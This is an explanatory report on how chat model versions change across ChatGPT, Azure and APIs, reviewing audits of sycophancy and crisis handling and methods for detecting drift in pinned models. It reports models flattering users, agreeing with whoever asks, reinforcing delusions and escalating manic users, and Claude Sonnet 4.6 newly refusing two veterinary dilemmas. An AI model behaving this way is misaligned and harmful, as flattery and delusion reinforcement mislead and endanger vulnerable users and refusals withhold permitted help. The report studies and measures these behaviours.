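Two of the summer updates are relevant to sycophancy, possibly in opposite directions. In June, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt better when users "push back on an answer", instead of repeating its original approach. The update reached chat-latest in the API the same day. It helps when users have clarified what they wanted, but it may also make the model give in when they are wrong, as when a customer mistakenly insists that a shop charged him twice. OpenAI published no test that separates the two cases.

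The August update seems to move away from engagement traits. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. The Japanese edition, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), adds that the model offers useful corrections when simply agreeing wouldn't help.

The August update also left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use. The model had come out in ChatGPT and the API on 9 July. Four weeks later, OpenAI updated the version in ordinary chats but not the one in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer tasks and for programming. In the API, it moved chat-latest to the updated version and logged no change to the behaviour of gpt-5.6-sol, the name it recommended for production. A customer who called gpt-5.6-sol after the update was therefore probably not using the version that subscribers were chatting with. This is encouraging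 for businesses that want to avoid consumer tuning, because OpenAI had a separate model for it.

The separation can also keep fixes from reaching API customers. According to Releasebot, on 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and reduced its "overly flattering language" for Free, Go and signed-out users. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI updated only the model they get after reaching their message limits, not the main GPT-6 model.

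OpenAI did not change the main model, so chat-latest, which follows it, did not need an update, and the changelog has no entry for that day. The main model's responses may have contained less flattery to begin with, or OpenAI may have had another reason to leave the model unchanged.

Free and Go users had been getting GPT-6 Luna, and the API has a model called gpt-6-luna, but the two may not be the same. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex in September, it noted that they were separate from the models in Chat. It hasn't stated which version gpt-6-luna matches, so it's unclear whether the API model had the same flattery and missed the fix. Developers have to test it to find out how much it flatters.

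### Azure's dated chat versions

Azure customers could hold on to a particular version of ChatGPT's model, which OpenAI's own chat aliases didn't allow. In May 2026, Microsoft listed six dated versions of the GPT-5 chat models:

| Model on Azure | Dated versions |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat | 7 August 2025; 3 October 2025 |
| gpt-5.1-chat | 13 November 2025 |
| gpt-5.2-chat | 11 December 2025; 10 February 2026 |
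| gpt-5.3-chat | 3 March 2026 |

A company could run the same prompts on both versions of gpt-5-chat while they were available and see how the distress update had changed its product. It could do the same with the two versions of gpt-5.2-chat to see the effect of the February change in tone. A customer using OpenAI's alias could make these comparisons only by saving answers before the alias switched to the new version.

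Microsoft's entry for gpt-5.3-chat lists only one version, dated 3 March, when the model launched, and nothing for the teaser fix of 16 March. Unless Microsoft replaced the model without changing the date, Azure customers still had the version with teasers two months later, long after customers using OpenAI's alias had received the fix. A frozen version keeps the model's existing habits, even those the provider later corrects elsewhere.

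Microsoft classes all six versions of the chat model as previews, advises against using them in production, and says it will upgrade every deployment to a later preview or a stable model. Azure customers could therefore delay an update but not refuse it indefinitely.

### ChatGPT seats in companies

Employees with ChatGPT Business or Enterprise seats use the app, so their model changes when the app's does. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to Chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on the same day, 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) state that administrators had no new preview period but could turn off access. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex, requiring Enterprise administrators to enable the model before anyone could use it.

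An administrator can delay the switch to a new model by turning it off, but OpenAI generally keeps older models in ChatGPT for only 90 days after releasing a successor. The older model's behaviour can also change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June without changing its name, so an employee who selected it every day would have used three versions by the end of June.

The same applies to assistants that companies build inside ChatGPT. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot with saved instructions, such as one that drafts replies to suppliers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it let Business, Enterprise and Edu customers keep the model in custom GPTs until 3 April. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs move automatically to the closest current model after a retirement. The company's instructions stay the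 same, but the custom GPT takes on any new engagement traits of the new model.

In this sense a ChatGPT seat is an unpinned deployment, even though no one at the company chose an alias. Companies with seats can at least check the API changelog for signs that their model has changed, because chat-latest now follows the model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated chat-latest on 24 November, employees' ChatGPT had probably changed too.

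### The o4-mini rollback

On 6 June 2025, six weeks after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back another faulty update. It had deployed the update, a new version of the small reasoning model o4-mini, less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. OpenAI's automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags, presumably marks that a filter puts on text that may break OpenAI's rules.

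OpenAI didn't say whether developers had received the faulty version, and the changelog has no entry for it. Microsoft lists only the original version of o4-mini, from April 2025, so customers who had pinned that version were probably unaffected.

Software detected the fault in o4-mini, and users were posting examples of GPT-4o's flattery within days in April. OpenAI hasn't explained how it noticed the later engagement traits, but it took longer to act on them. It acted on the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant after 13 days, and on the flattery in GPT-6 three weeks after 8 October, when Free and Go users began to receive that model. A monitor that counts content flags would be unlikely to catch either habit, because compliments and teasers don't break content rules.

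## Audits comparing ChatGPT with its API endpoints

Checking whether a model behaves the same in ChatGPT and through the API requires holding the same conversations in both and scoring them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by a team based mainly at Princeton University, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its API tests, run in early October 2025, used the chat aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest.

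### Simulated users and human graders

The team took most of its method from *Spiral-Bench*, Paech's test of sycophancy and delusion. In the test, one language model plays a suggestible user, the model under test answers, and a third model grades the transcript. The full benchmark has 30 opening prompts, each leading to a 20-turn conversation. Paech later co-authored the Princeton study.

The Princeton team used 14 of the 30 prompts. Five came from a user with signs of mania or psychosis and five from a user drawn to conspiracy theories. The other four were more speculative, such as a question about whether being shut down feels like anything to the chatbot. In one of the mania prompts, the user has slept two hours, believes the elevators are stopping at the floors he thinks of, and wants a plan for using this state.

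Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played the user, with instructions to trust the chatbot and follow it into delusional thinking but not lead it there. Each prompt started four conversations, one in the app and one through the API alias for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, for a total of 56. For the app, research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand, using new Plus accounts and temporary chats so that nothing carried over between conversations. The API requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models.

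Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a single reply could contain several instances of the same behaviour.

The study's main measure is mean behaviour intensity. The researchers added up the strengths of each instance of a behaviour in a reply, averaged these totals over the replies in a conversation, and then averaged across conversations. Suppose a conversation has four replies. The first contains one mild compliment (1), the third contains a moderate and a strong one (2 + 3), and the other two contain none. The conversation's sycophancy score is 6 / 4 = 1.5. If a second conversation scores 0.5, the mean behaviour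 intensity is 1.0. A model that gave one mild compliment in every reply would also score 1.0, so the measure can't distinguish frequent mild flattery from less frequent but stronger flattery.

### GPT-4o with and without the app

These are the human graders' average scores for the totals and for five of the eight behaviours:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, alias | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, alias | GPT-5, app |
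|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Help referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API alias as in the app. Since no instance can score more than 3, a total of 12.70 means graders flagged an average of at least four passages per reply. Positive behaviour was about eight times stronger in the app.

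The largest ratio is for help referral, where the app scored about 40 times as high as the alias. The alias's score of 0.02 comes to only about six points of strength over the 280 replies in each condition, so a few more referrals would have changed the ratio a lot. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o fairly often told a distressed user to seek help when accessed in the app, and almost never did when accessed through the alias.

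The alias scored 0.32 higher than the app on sycophancy, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.5, if the two sets of conversations are independent). For GPT-5, the two scores were almost identical. Both aliases therefore behaved much like ChatGPT on the trait that matters most here. The alias and the app differed in what the model did after the praise, particularly in whether it built on a delusion or sent the user to someone who could help.

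Part of the app's advantage probably came from routing. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT had begun switching individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. From 3 October OpenAI sent such messages to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. GPT-5 may therefore have written some of the app replies that the study attributes to GPT-4o. One grader wrote of a conversation about mania that ChatGPT "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". The researchers found no sign that the API also routed messages this way.

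The results by topic fit this explanation, since a router that screens for distress would be most likely to act in conversations about mania or psychosis. In the app, GPT-4o's positive behaviour outweighed the negative in three of the five conversations on those topics, while the negative behaviour was stronger in all five conversations about conspiracies.

Routing doesn't obviously explain the timing, though. GPT-4o's referrals in the app peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. After about turn 15, the app reinforced delusions and escalated as much as the alias did. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt might lose influence this way as a conversation grows, but that is a guess.

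The GPT-4o results mean that a business using an alias can get a chatbot's engagement traits without the safeguards the provider has built around them. If a company had run a journaling app on chatgpt-4o-latest in October 2025, its users would have received about as much praise as ChatGPT's users, but a user who described being followed by aircraft would have been much less likely to be advised to talk to a doctor. The company would have had to build that protection itself, for instance with a filter that detects signs of crisis and hands the conversation to a person, though a product such as a parcel-tracking bot has less need for one.

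GPT-5's alias showed more positive behaviour and slightly less negative behaviour than the app, although with 14 conversations on each side, both differences could be chance. This is consistent with OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant having reached the alias. If OpenAI had relied only on routing to protect GPT-5's users, the alias would probably have behaved worse than the app, as GPT-4o's alias did.

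GPT-5 still flattered users. The paper describes it as averaging nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn in the app. This slightly overstates the frequency, because a score of 0.78 means at most four instances in every five replies, and fewer if some were strong. But graders scored it higher for sycophancy than for pushback, even in conversations where the user badly needed contradicting.

### The reversal between August and October 2025

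The study also compared its API results with those from Spiral-Bench's original run on the same 14 prompts in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 came out. The behaviour of GPT-4o's alias had barely changed, but gpt-5-chat-latest went from showing about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August to roughly the reverse in October.

These ratios come from GPT-5's grades, because the August run had no human graders. The research assistants saw a smaller imbalance in October, with 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, or about 2.6 to 1, but the model still behaved very differently from the one in August. The paper reports the reversal only for the totals, so it isn't clear how much of it came from a fall in sycophancy.

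OpenAI had announced a likely cause of the change. Its 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant was aimed at the situations that Spiral-Bench simulates, but the study's timeline of changes to ChatGPT in 2025 omits this update. The researchers are therefore only partly right to present the change as an example of how opaque model updates are.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the version of 15 August. On a test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. On a test of emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores exaggerate how often the August model failed in ordinary use. Both the subject of these tests and the direction of the change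 match the reversal on Spiral-Bench.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company taught the model not to affirm ungrounded beliefs. Affirming such beliefs is close to what Spiral-Bench grades as delusion reinforcement. Microsoft's 3 October version of gpt-5-chat suggests that the retrained weights also reached the API.

This explanation is uncertain because OpenAI's notes don't confirm that gpt-5-chat-latest changed with the update, and the paper doesn't give exact dates for its October tests. If the team finished testing on October 1 or 2, the update can't be the cause, unless OpenAI changed gpt-5-chat-latest before announcing the update to ChatGPT users.

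A difference between the two test runs is a less likely explanation. Spiral-Bench grades replies in chunks, while the Princeton team had them graded one at a time, which might shift the scores somewhat. But GPT-4o's alias scored about the same under both procedures, so whatever changed was specific to GPT-5.

The announced update is therefore the best explanation, and it makes the episode less mysterious than the paper suggests. However, the API changelog did not mention the update.

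### How far to trust the scores

The study has only 14 conversations in each condition. That is enough to detect a gap as large as GPT-4o's in total negative behaviour, which is about 2.7 times its standard error, but not enough to tell whether the smaller differences for GPT-5 are due to chance.

Its two graders, both research assistants, also often disagreed. The correlation between their scores for individual replies was 0.41 across all eight behaviours (1 would be perfect agreement), 0.68 for help referral and only 0.21 for sycophancy. Most people can recognise a crisis line number, but readers differ on whether a reply is flattering or just polite. So the finding about referrals is fairly solid, while the sycophancy scores could be nearly equal partly because the grading was noisy.

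The graders' notes show that they knew which model they were reading, and this could have biased their scores. GPT-5's grades showed the same overall pattern, which is some reassurance, but half of the conversations it graded came from a closely related model.

OpenRouter, which relays requests from the researcher to OpenAI, is another possible source of error. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using it for their audit after finding that its results differed from those of the providers' own endpoints by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. OpenRouter probably didn't cause the GPT-4o gap, because requests to GPT-5 also went through it and the GPT-5 alias did no worse than the app.

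The main limit for a business reader is the conversations, which are long, personal and designed to go wrong, and include no requests for a refund or a code review. The results may also depend on the character that Kimi K2 plays. *AI Induced Psychosis*, an investigation posted on the Alignment Forum, notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. The temporary chats also excluded memory, which OpenAI has said can make flattery worse, so everyday ChatGPT may have been more sycophantic than it was in this test.

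### A larger audit with the opposite result

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the closest matching API models. They used nine benchmarks, one of them for sycophancy, and sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and chat history and opened a fresh chat for every question.

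The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. For 100 posts where the forum sided with the writer, the benchmark adds a version of each rewritten from the other side, in which the writer is at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is agreeing with whoever is asking. Wang and colleagues report how often models avoided this. The table below inverts their scores to show how often each model sided with both writers.

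| System | API name | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | claude-opus-4-6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | gemini-3-flash-preview | 14.2% | 33.2% |
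| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | gemini-3-flash-preview | 13.4% | 21.2% |

In six of the seven systems, the app was more sycophantic than the API, by 8 to 28 percentage points. The average gap was about 12 points, the largest on any of the nine benchmarks. The exception was GPT-5.3 Instant, the only system the researchers reached through a chat alias. The alias sided with both writers slightly more often than the app did, but the difference could be due to chance.

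This does not necessarily contradict the Princeton study, where GPT-4o behaved better in the app, because the two studies measured different things. A quarrel over a wedding invitation would not trigger a crisis router, so the Stanford test leaves out safeguards that may have helped GPT-4o in the Princeton study. On sycophancy alone, the studies agree fairly well. Between them they tested three chat aliases, and each was about as sycophantic as the app. The dated snapshots and other ordinary API models were less sycophantic.

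Three cases is a small sample, and the match for GPT-5.3 Instant may be partly luck. Wang and colleagues repeated the API tests for five systems, using publicly circulated system prompts said to be the apps' own. With such a prompt, gpt-5.3-chat-latest sided with both writers 43.5% of the time, well above the app's 29.4%. Either the circulated prompt was out of date or something else in the app lowered the rate.

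The prompts also affected other models. GPT-5.4 rose from 15.2% to 26.6%, close to the app's rate, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast rose from 14.2% to 44.1%, well above it. Claude Sonnet barely changed, and Claude Opus fell to 12.0%. Copying a consumer prompt into a business product can therefore make the API model more sycophantic than it is without the prompt. Some of the sycophancy in these apps may also come from their prompts, in which case it wouldn't reach the API.

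Wang and colleagues also tested plain GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, which makes it a closer match for a fast chat model. It sided with both writers in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 32.4% for gpt-5.3-chat-latest. GPT-5.4 is newer, so the difference could come from the model generation rather than chat tuning. However, general improvement is a poor explanation, because GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored lower than gpt-5.3-chat-latest on each of the other eight benchmarks. A developer choosing between the two in the spring of 2026 would have got less sycophancy from plain GPT-5.4.

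The ChatGPT accounts in this audit were Enterprise accounts, which companies buy for their employees. An employee who described a dispute with a colleague to GPT-5.4 Thinking in the app was more likely to be told he was right than one who used a tool his company had built on the dated API snapshot.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't reveal exactly which model version answers in their apps, so different weights could explain part of the gap the audit found. The scoring also checks only the first 150 characters of a reply for a verdict, so a model that found the writer at fault and then praised his honesty at length would pass.

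### Gaps in both directions

Studies of other behaviours suggest no general rule about whether an app or its API is better behaved. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both their apps and their APIs, and found less hostility in the API answers. Hostility is nearly the opposite of flattery, so this result is weak evidence about engagement traits, but it goes against the expectation that apps are more restrained.

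Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15 through the API and about 36 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 75 through the API, but most of its web answers were a bare zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat gave similar ratings in both, 24.5 through the API and 21.7 on the web. The prompt didn't state what the user believed, so these ratings don't measure sycophancy.

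Their earlier tests also found a change in Grok 4 that appeared on the web but not through the API. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. By the second week of November, they had settled at around 71. The average rating through the API was 24.8 both times. A post that Elon Musk shared on 7 November attributed an update to Grok's system prompts, which would explain why developers didn't see the change.

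## Repeated tests of pinned models

A company that pins a model version expects it to behave the same in December as it did in June. To check, the company has to separate real changes from the ordinary variation in the model's answers, a step published studies often skip.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of changing models, compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the June versions and found large changes on several tasks. OpenAI had released new versions in between, so the study measured the effect of an upgrade. It doesn't show whether the March version of GPT-4 still behaved the same way in June, which would matter to a customer who had pinned it.

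*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports a test in which the same version answered the same questions twice. The two sets of answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Any later comparison has to allow for such disagreement.

### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Answers from an API vary even at a temperature of 0, which should remove randomness from word choice. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini at that setting. Thirty attempts produced the equivalent of about seven different texts, compared with about three for a small Llama model run locally. The texts shared most of their words. The exact figures are weak evidence because the paper's version name for GPT-4o mini doesn't match OpenAI's date format, but Nicholson cites earlier work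 that found the same effect.

Rounding is one reason a pinned model can give different answers to the same prompt. A provider's servers process many requests together, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic can change the rounding enough to make the model choose a different word when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer then follows from that word.

A tester therefore needs a null test, which compares a version with itself when nothing should have changed. Suppose a company has 200 prompts in which a customer states something false, and it counts how often its pinned model agrees. It runs the test twice on one afternoon in June and again in August, with these invented results:

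| Comparison | Answers that switched | Toward agreeing | Toward correcting | Net change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, first run and second run | 14 | 8 | 6 | +1 point |
| June, first run, and August | 26 | 19 | 7 | +6 points |

In June, 7% of the answers switched although the model was the same. If a model hasn't changed, each switch is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. June's split of 8 to 6 is ordinary. A split at least as lopsided as August's 19 to 7 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so that looks like a real change. If August had instead brought 14 switches split 10 to 4, agreement would have risen by 3 points, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 18% of the time.

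The same arithmetic limits what a company can conclude when it finds no clear change. If the August run had looked like the second June run, the margin of error would have been almost 4 points, and the company could have ruled out only a rise of more than about 5 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts. A team that tracks 20 habits this way, each at the usual 5% threshold, should expect about one false alarm each time it compares two runs.

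*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas and later sent identical prompts to three of them again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither Claude model's average moved by more than 0.007.

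Luna was noisy but showed no overall drift. A company that only counted changed answers might have mistaken the noise for drift. These results are also good evidence that models' behavior can stay stable under one name for at least a few weeks.

### Two ways to detect a change

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that doesn't require anyone to grade the answers. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from two sources, which could be the same API name in June and in August. Two answers count as similar if they often have the same character in the same position. In simplified form:

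distance = average similarity within June + average similarity within August − 2 × average similarity between June and August

Suppose two June answers match in 12 positions on average, two August answers also match in 12, and a June answer matches an August answer in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester runs a null test, shuffling the June and August labels many times and recalculating the distance each time. This shows what distances arise by chance. A real change should give a larger distance than nearly all of the shuffled sets.

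With about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% in simulations, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included hidden watermarks and weights stored at lower precision. The test also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Training on computer code detectably changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Secretly retraining a pinned model for one purpose would therefore probably cause detectable changes in its answers on other subjects.

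In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, whose weights Meta has published. Eleven gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights, and some were as far off as a different model would be. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers. A business that rents an open-weight model may not get quite the model it expects, even if the name is correct. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so customers could test the services themselves.

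This audit compared providers with Meta's weights. Gao and colleagues suggest the test could also compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. Customers of GPT or Claude would need this version because they have no published weights to use as a reference, and they would have to save answers in advance. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later method by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the API, but it can't be used on closed models because it also needs typically 100 answers per prompt from a copy of the model that the tester runs locally.

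The test responds to any difference, including harmless rewording. In the audit, the distance between two sources was only moderately related to the difference in their coding scores. A company that detected a change would still have to check whether its model had become more flattering.

Kaplan measures particular habits instead. Each question is meant to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a second model sorts the answers into categories. Most questions come in six paraphrases. The analysis treats the six as one unit because their answers tend to be correlated, and counting them separately would make the results look more precise than they are.

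To test the method, Kaplan created drift of known strength by training two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The null test came out at zero, as it should, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the judge, so adding questions helps more than improving the judge. The drift was concentrated in some dispositions, so a single average over all of them would have missed it. A company that tracks one overall quality score could miss a rise in flattery for the same reason.

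With reasoning switched on, so that it wrote intermediate steps before answering, Qwen drifted no more than a model trained only on correct advice, until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced answers that drifted steadily further as the harmful share grew. So if a provider reduced how much a model reasons, habits already in the weights might start to show, even if the weights stayed the same.

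Kaplan deliberately caused this drift in small models, so the study is evidence that testers can measure drift, but not of how often providers' pinned models change. Kaplan also notes that a judge's biases cancel out only if they are the same before and after the tested model changes. A company that uses an API model as its judge therefore also has to account for changes in the judge.

### Exact zeros from a GPT-4o judge

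Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports such a change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot. DeepSeek-chat answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as arguing from first principles or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one produced by a standard step-by-step strategy. A win increased the strategy's weight, which made the program choose it more often, and a loss reduced the weight.

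Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Liu's program trained one set of weights on visual tasks alone and another on text tasks followed by visual tasks, then measured the distance between them. The distance is zero only if the two sets are identical.

In May 2026, eight runs of the experiment gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, with a mean of 1.176. In June, eight runs of the same experiment all gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the snapshot without announcing it and called this the only plausible explanation.

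A fault in the test pipeline is more likely. The program picks strategies at random and DeepSeek's answers vary, so the two sets of weights should differ slightly even if the judge's preferences had changed completely. The experiment would produce exact zeros if the weights never moved. This could happen if GPT-4o returned empty replies or error messages and the program skipped the update.

A separate GPT-4o test in the paper also fits this explanation. The accuracy and the spread of the weights were both zero, and Liu excluded the result as a "data artifact". A spread of zero means that every strategy still had the same weight. Zeros also appeared with other judges, in 83% of one batch of runs with a Qwen model and 97% of runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers. Liu suggests that DeepSeek may have been a poor judge, which could explain some of its zeros.

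On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment using the same GPT-4o model name but a different service. The effect returned, measuring 1.25 and 1.01 in two versions of the experiment, with no zeros in ten runs. For an update to have caused the earlier zeros, OpenAI would have had to change a dated snapshot and change it back within weeks, without announcing either change. A temporary fault in Liu's program, or at the intermediary that relayed the May and June requests, is a much simpler explanation. The intermediary could also have temporarily substituted another model, which would have affected its customers without any change to OpenAI's snapshot.

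Liu correctly calculates that the difference between May and June is far too large to be chance, but a broken pipeline would also produce a huge difference. Real verdicts in GPT-4o's raw replies from June would point to a changed model, while blanks or errors would point to a fault in the pipeline. Without those replies, the experiment is weak evidence of a silent update.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August

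Huang has better evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same. A supplement to the study on moral dilemmas compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 on 768 matched trials. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind this name.

Huang tracked two ways the form of a question can sway a model. The first is the order in which the options are printed. The second is whether the question asks "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", which a consistent model should answer in opposite ways. On both measures, zero means no effect. With reasoning switched off, the order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 in seven weeks, while the approve–oppose measure was −0.273 both times.

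This result is harder to dismiss than Liu's because a generally broken pipeline would be unlikely to halve one measure and leave the other unchanged. However, the halving is based on only 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%, which supports the direction of the change, but Huang doesn't regard the size of the fall as precise.

The study also lacks a direct null test for the order effect in Sonnet 4.6. Huang's repeatability figures come from other models and describe their average position on the dilemmas, which may be steadier than an order effect. The requests weren't quite identical either, because the command-line client added the date and its own version number to the model's input.

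Huang found larger changes in how much Sonnet 4.6 reasoned. When the customer asked for low effort, the model reasoned in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. At maximum effort, it still produced about 80% as much reasoning in August as in June. Huang therefore thinks the policy for when to reason had changed, not the model's ability to reason. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas.

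The reasoning policy can't explain the smaller order effect, because reasoning was off in those trials. Huang couldn't identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic about any of these changes. Anthropic's documentation warns that serving-layer changes can cause "minor differences", but a customer who had chosen low effort might consider the complete loss of reasoning a major difference.

It is unknown whether this loss made Sonnet 4.6 more sycophantic. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, turning reasoning off made little difference to GPT-5.4's sycophancy.

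Huang also found that changes in a customer's own software can look like drift in a pinned model. By default, the Claude command-line client wrapped each question in a 17,766-character system prompt and described 30 tools to the model. Even a stripped-down configuration added some text, and a later release changed how the client numbered messages. Huang recommends calling the API directly and recording every setting.

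### Changes that providers have acknowledged

Providers have announced some changes to models whose names stayed the same, so those changes can be identified without statistical tests. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced faster inference software for GPT-5.2. On 13 March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it fixed a small fault in how that model handled images. It told customers that some image tasks might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. In September, it repaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna three days after their release.

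OpenAI stated that the weights were unchanged in February, but made no such statement about March or September. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model can use, and it is usually a trained network with its own weights. The repairs could therefore have involved new code, new weights or both, and customers can't tell which. They would probably not have affected a support bot that handles only text.

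In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

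One bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later found that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3 (*Model output quality*, 2025). Claude models of that period had dated names, but using them did not protect customers from the bugs, because the faults were in the systems running the models rather than in the weights.

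Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. A customer's own tests could easily have missed the problem. If a fault affects 1% of requests, it will affect about two answers in a 200-prompt test, far fewer than the 14 that switched between identical runs in the earlier example.

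In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues saw nowhere that drift could happen, because every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). That rules out changes to the file, but the 2025 bugs were in the infrastructure.

### "Pinned weights are not pinned behavior"

Huang uses this phrase to describe the Sonnet 4.6 results. It is literally accurate, because the providers' own announcements show that faults and repairs outside the language model's weights have changed what customers received under a fixed name. The phrase doesn't imply that providers secretly retrain pinned models. Liu's zeros probably came from a fault, and Huang's results are compatible with unchanged weights.

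None of these studies tested whether a pinned model's engagement traits changed. Liu measured a judge's influence on another program, Huang measured the effects of question wording, and Gao and colleagues tested whether texts differed at all. Kaplan mentions sycophancy as a trait developers test for, but the experiments cover self-interest, acceptance of oversight and compliance with harmful requests. The closest published result is the 2025 reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest, which is a chat alias rather than a dated snapshot. There seems to be no published test of whether a dated snapshot becomes more sycophantic over time.

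A pinned model is fairly unlikely to acquire an engagement trait such as flattery by accident. A software fault is more likely to garble text or misread a picture. To make a pinned deployment more flattering, a provider would probably have to add a hidden instruction, send requests to a different model, or alter the reasoning so that an existing tendency showed more. ChatGPT already routes some messages to other models, but the Princeton team found no sign of this in the API.

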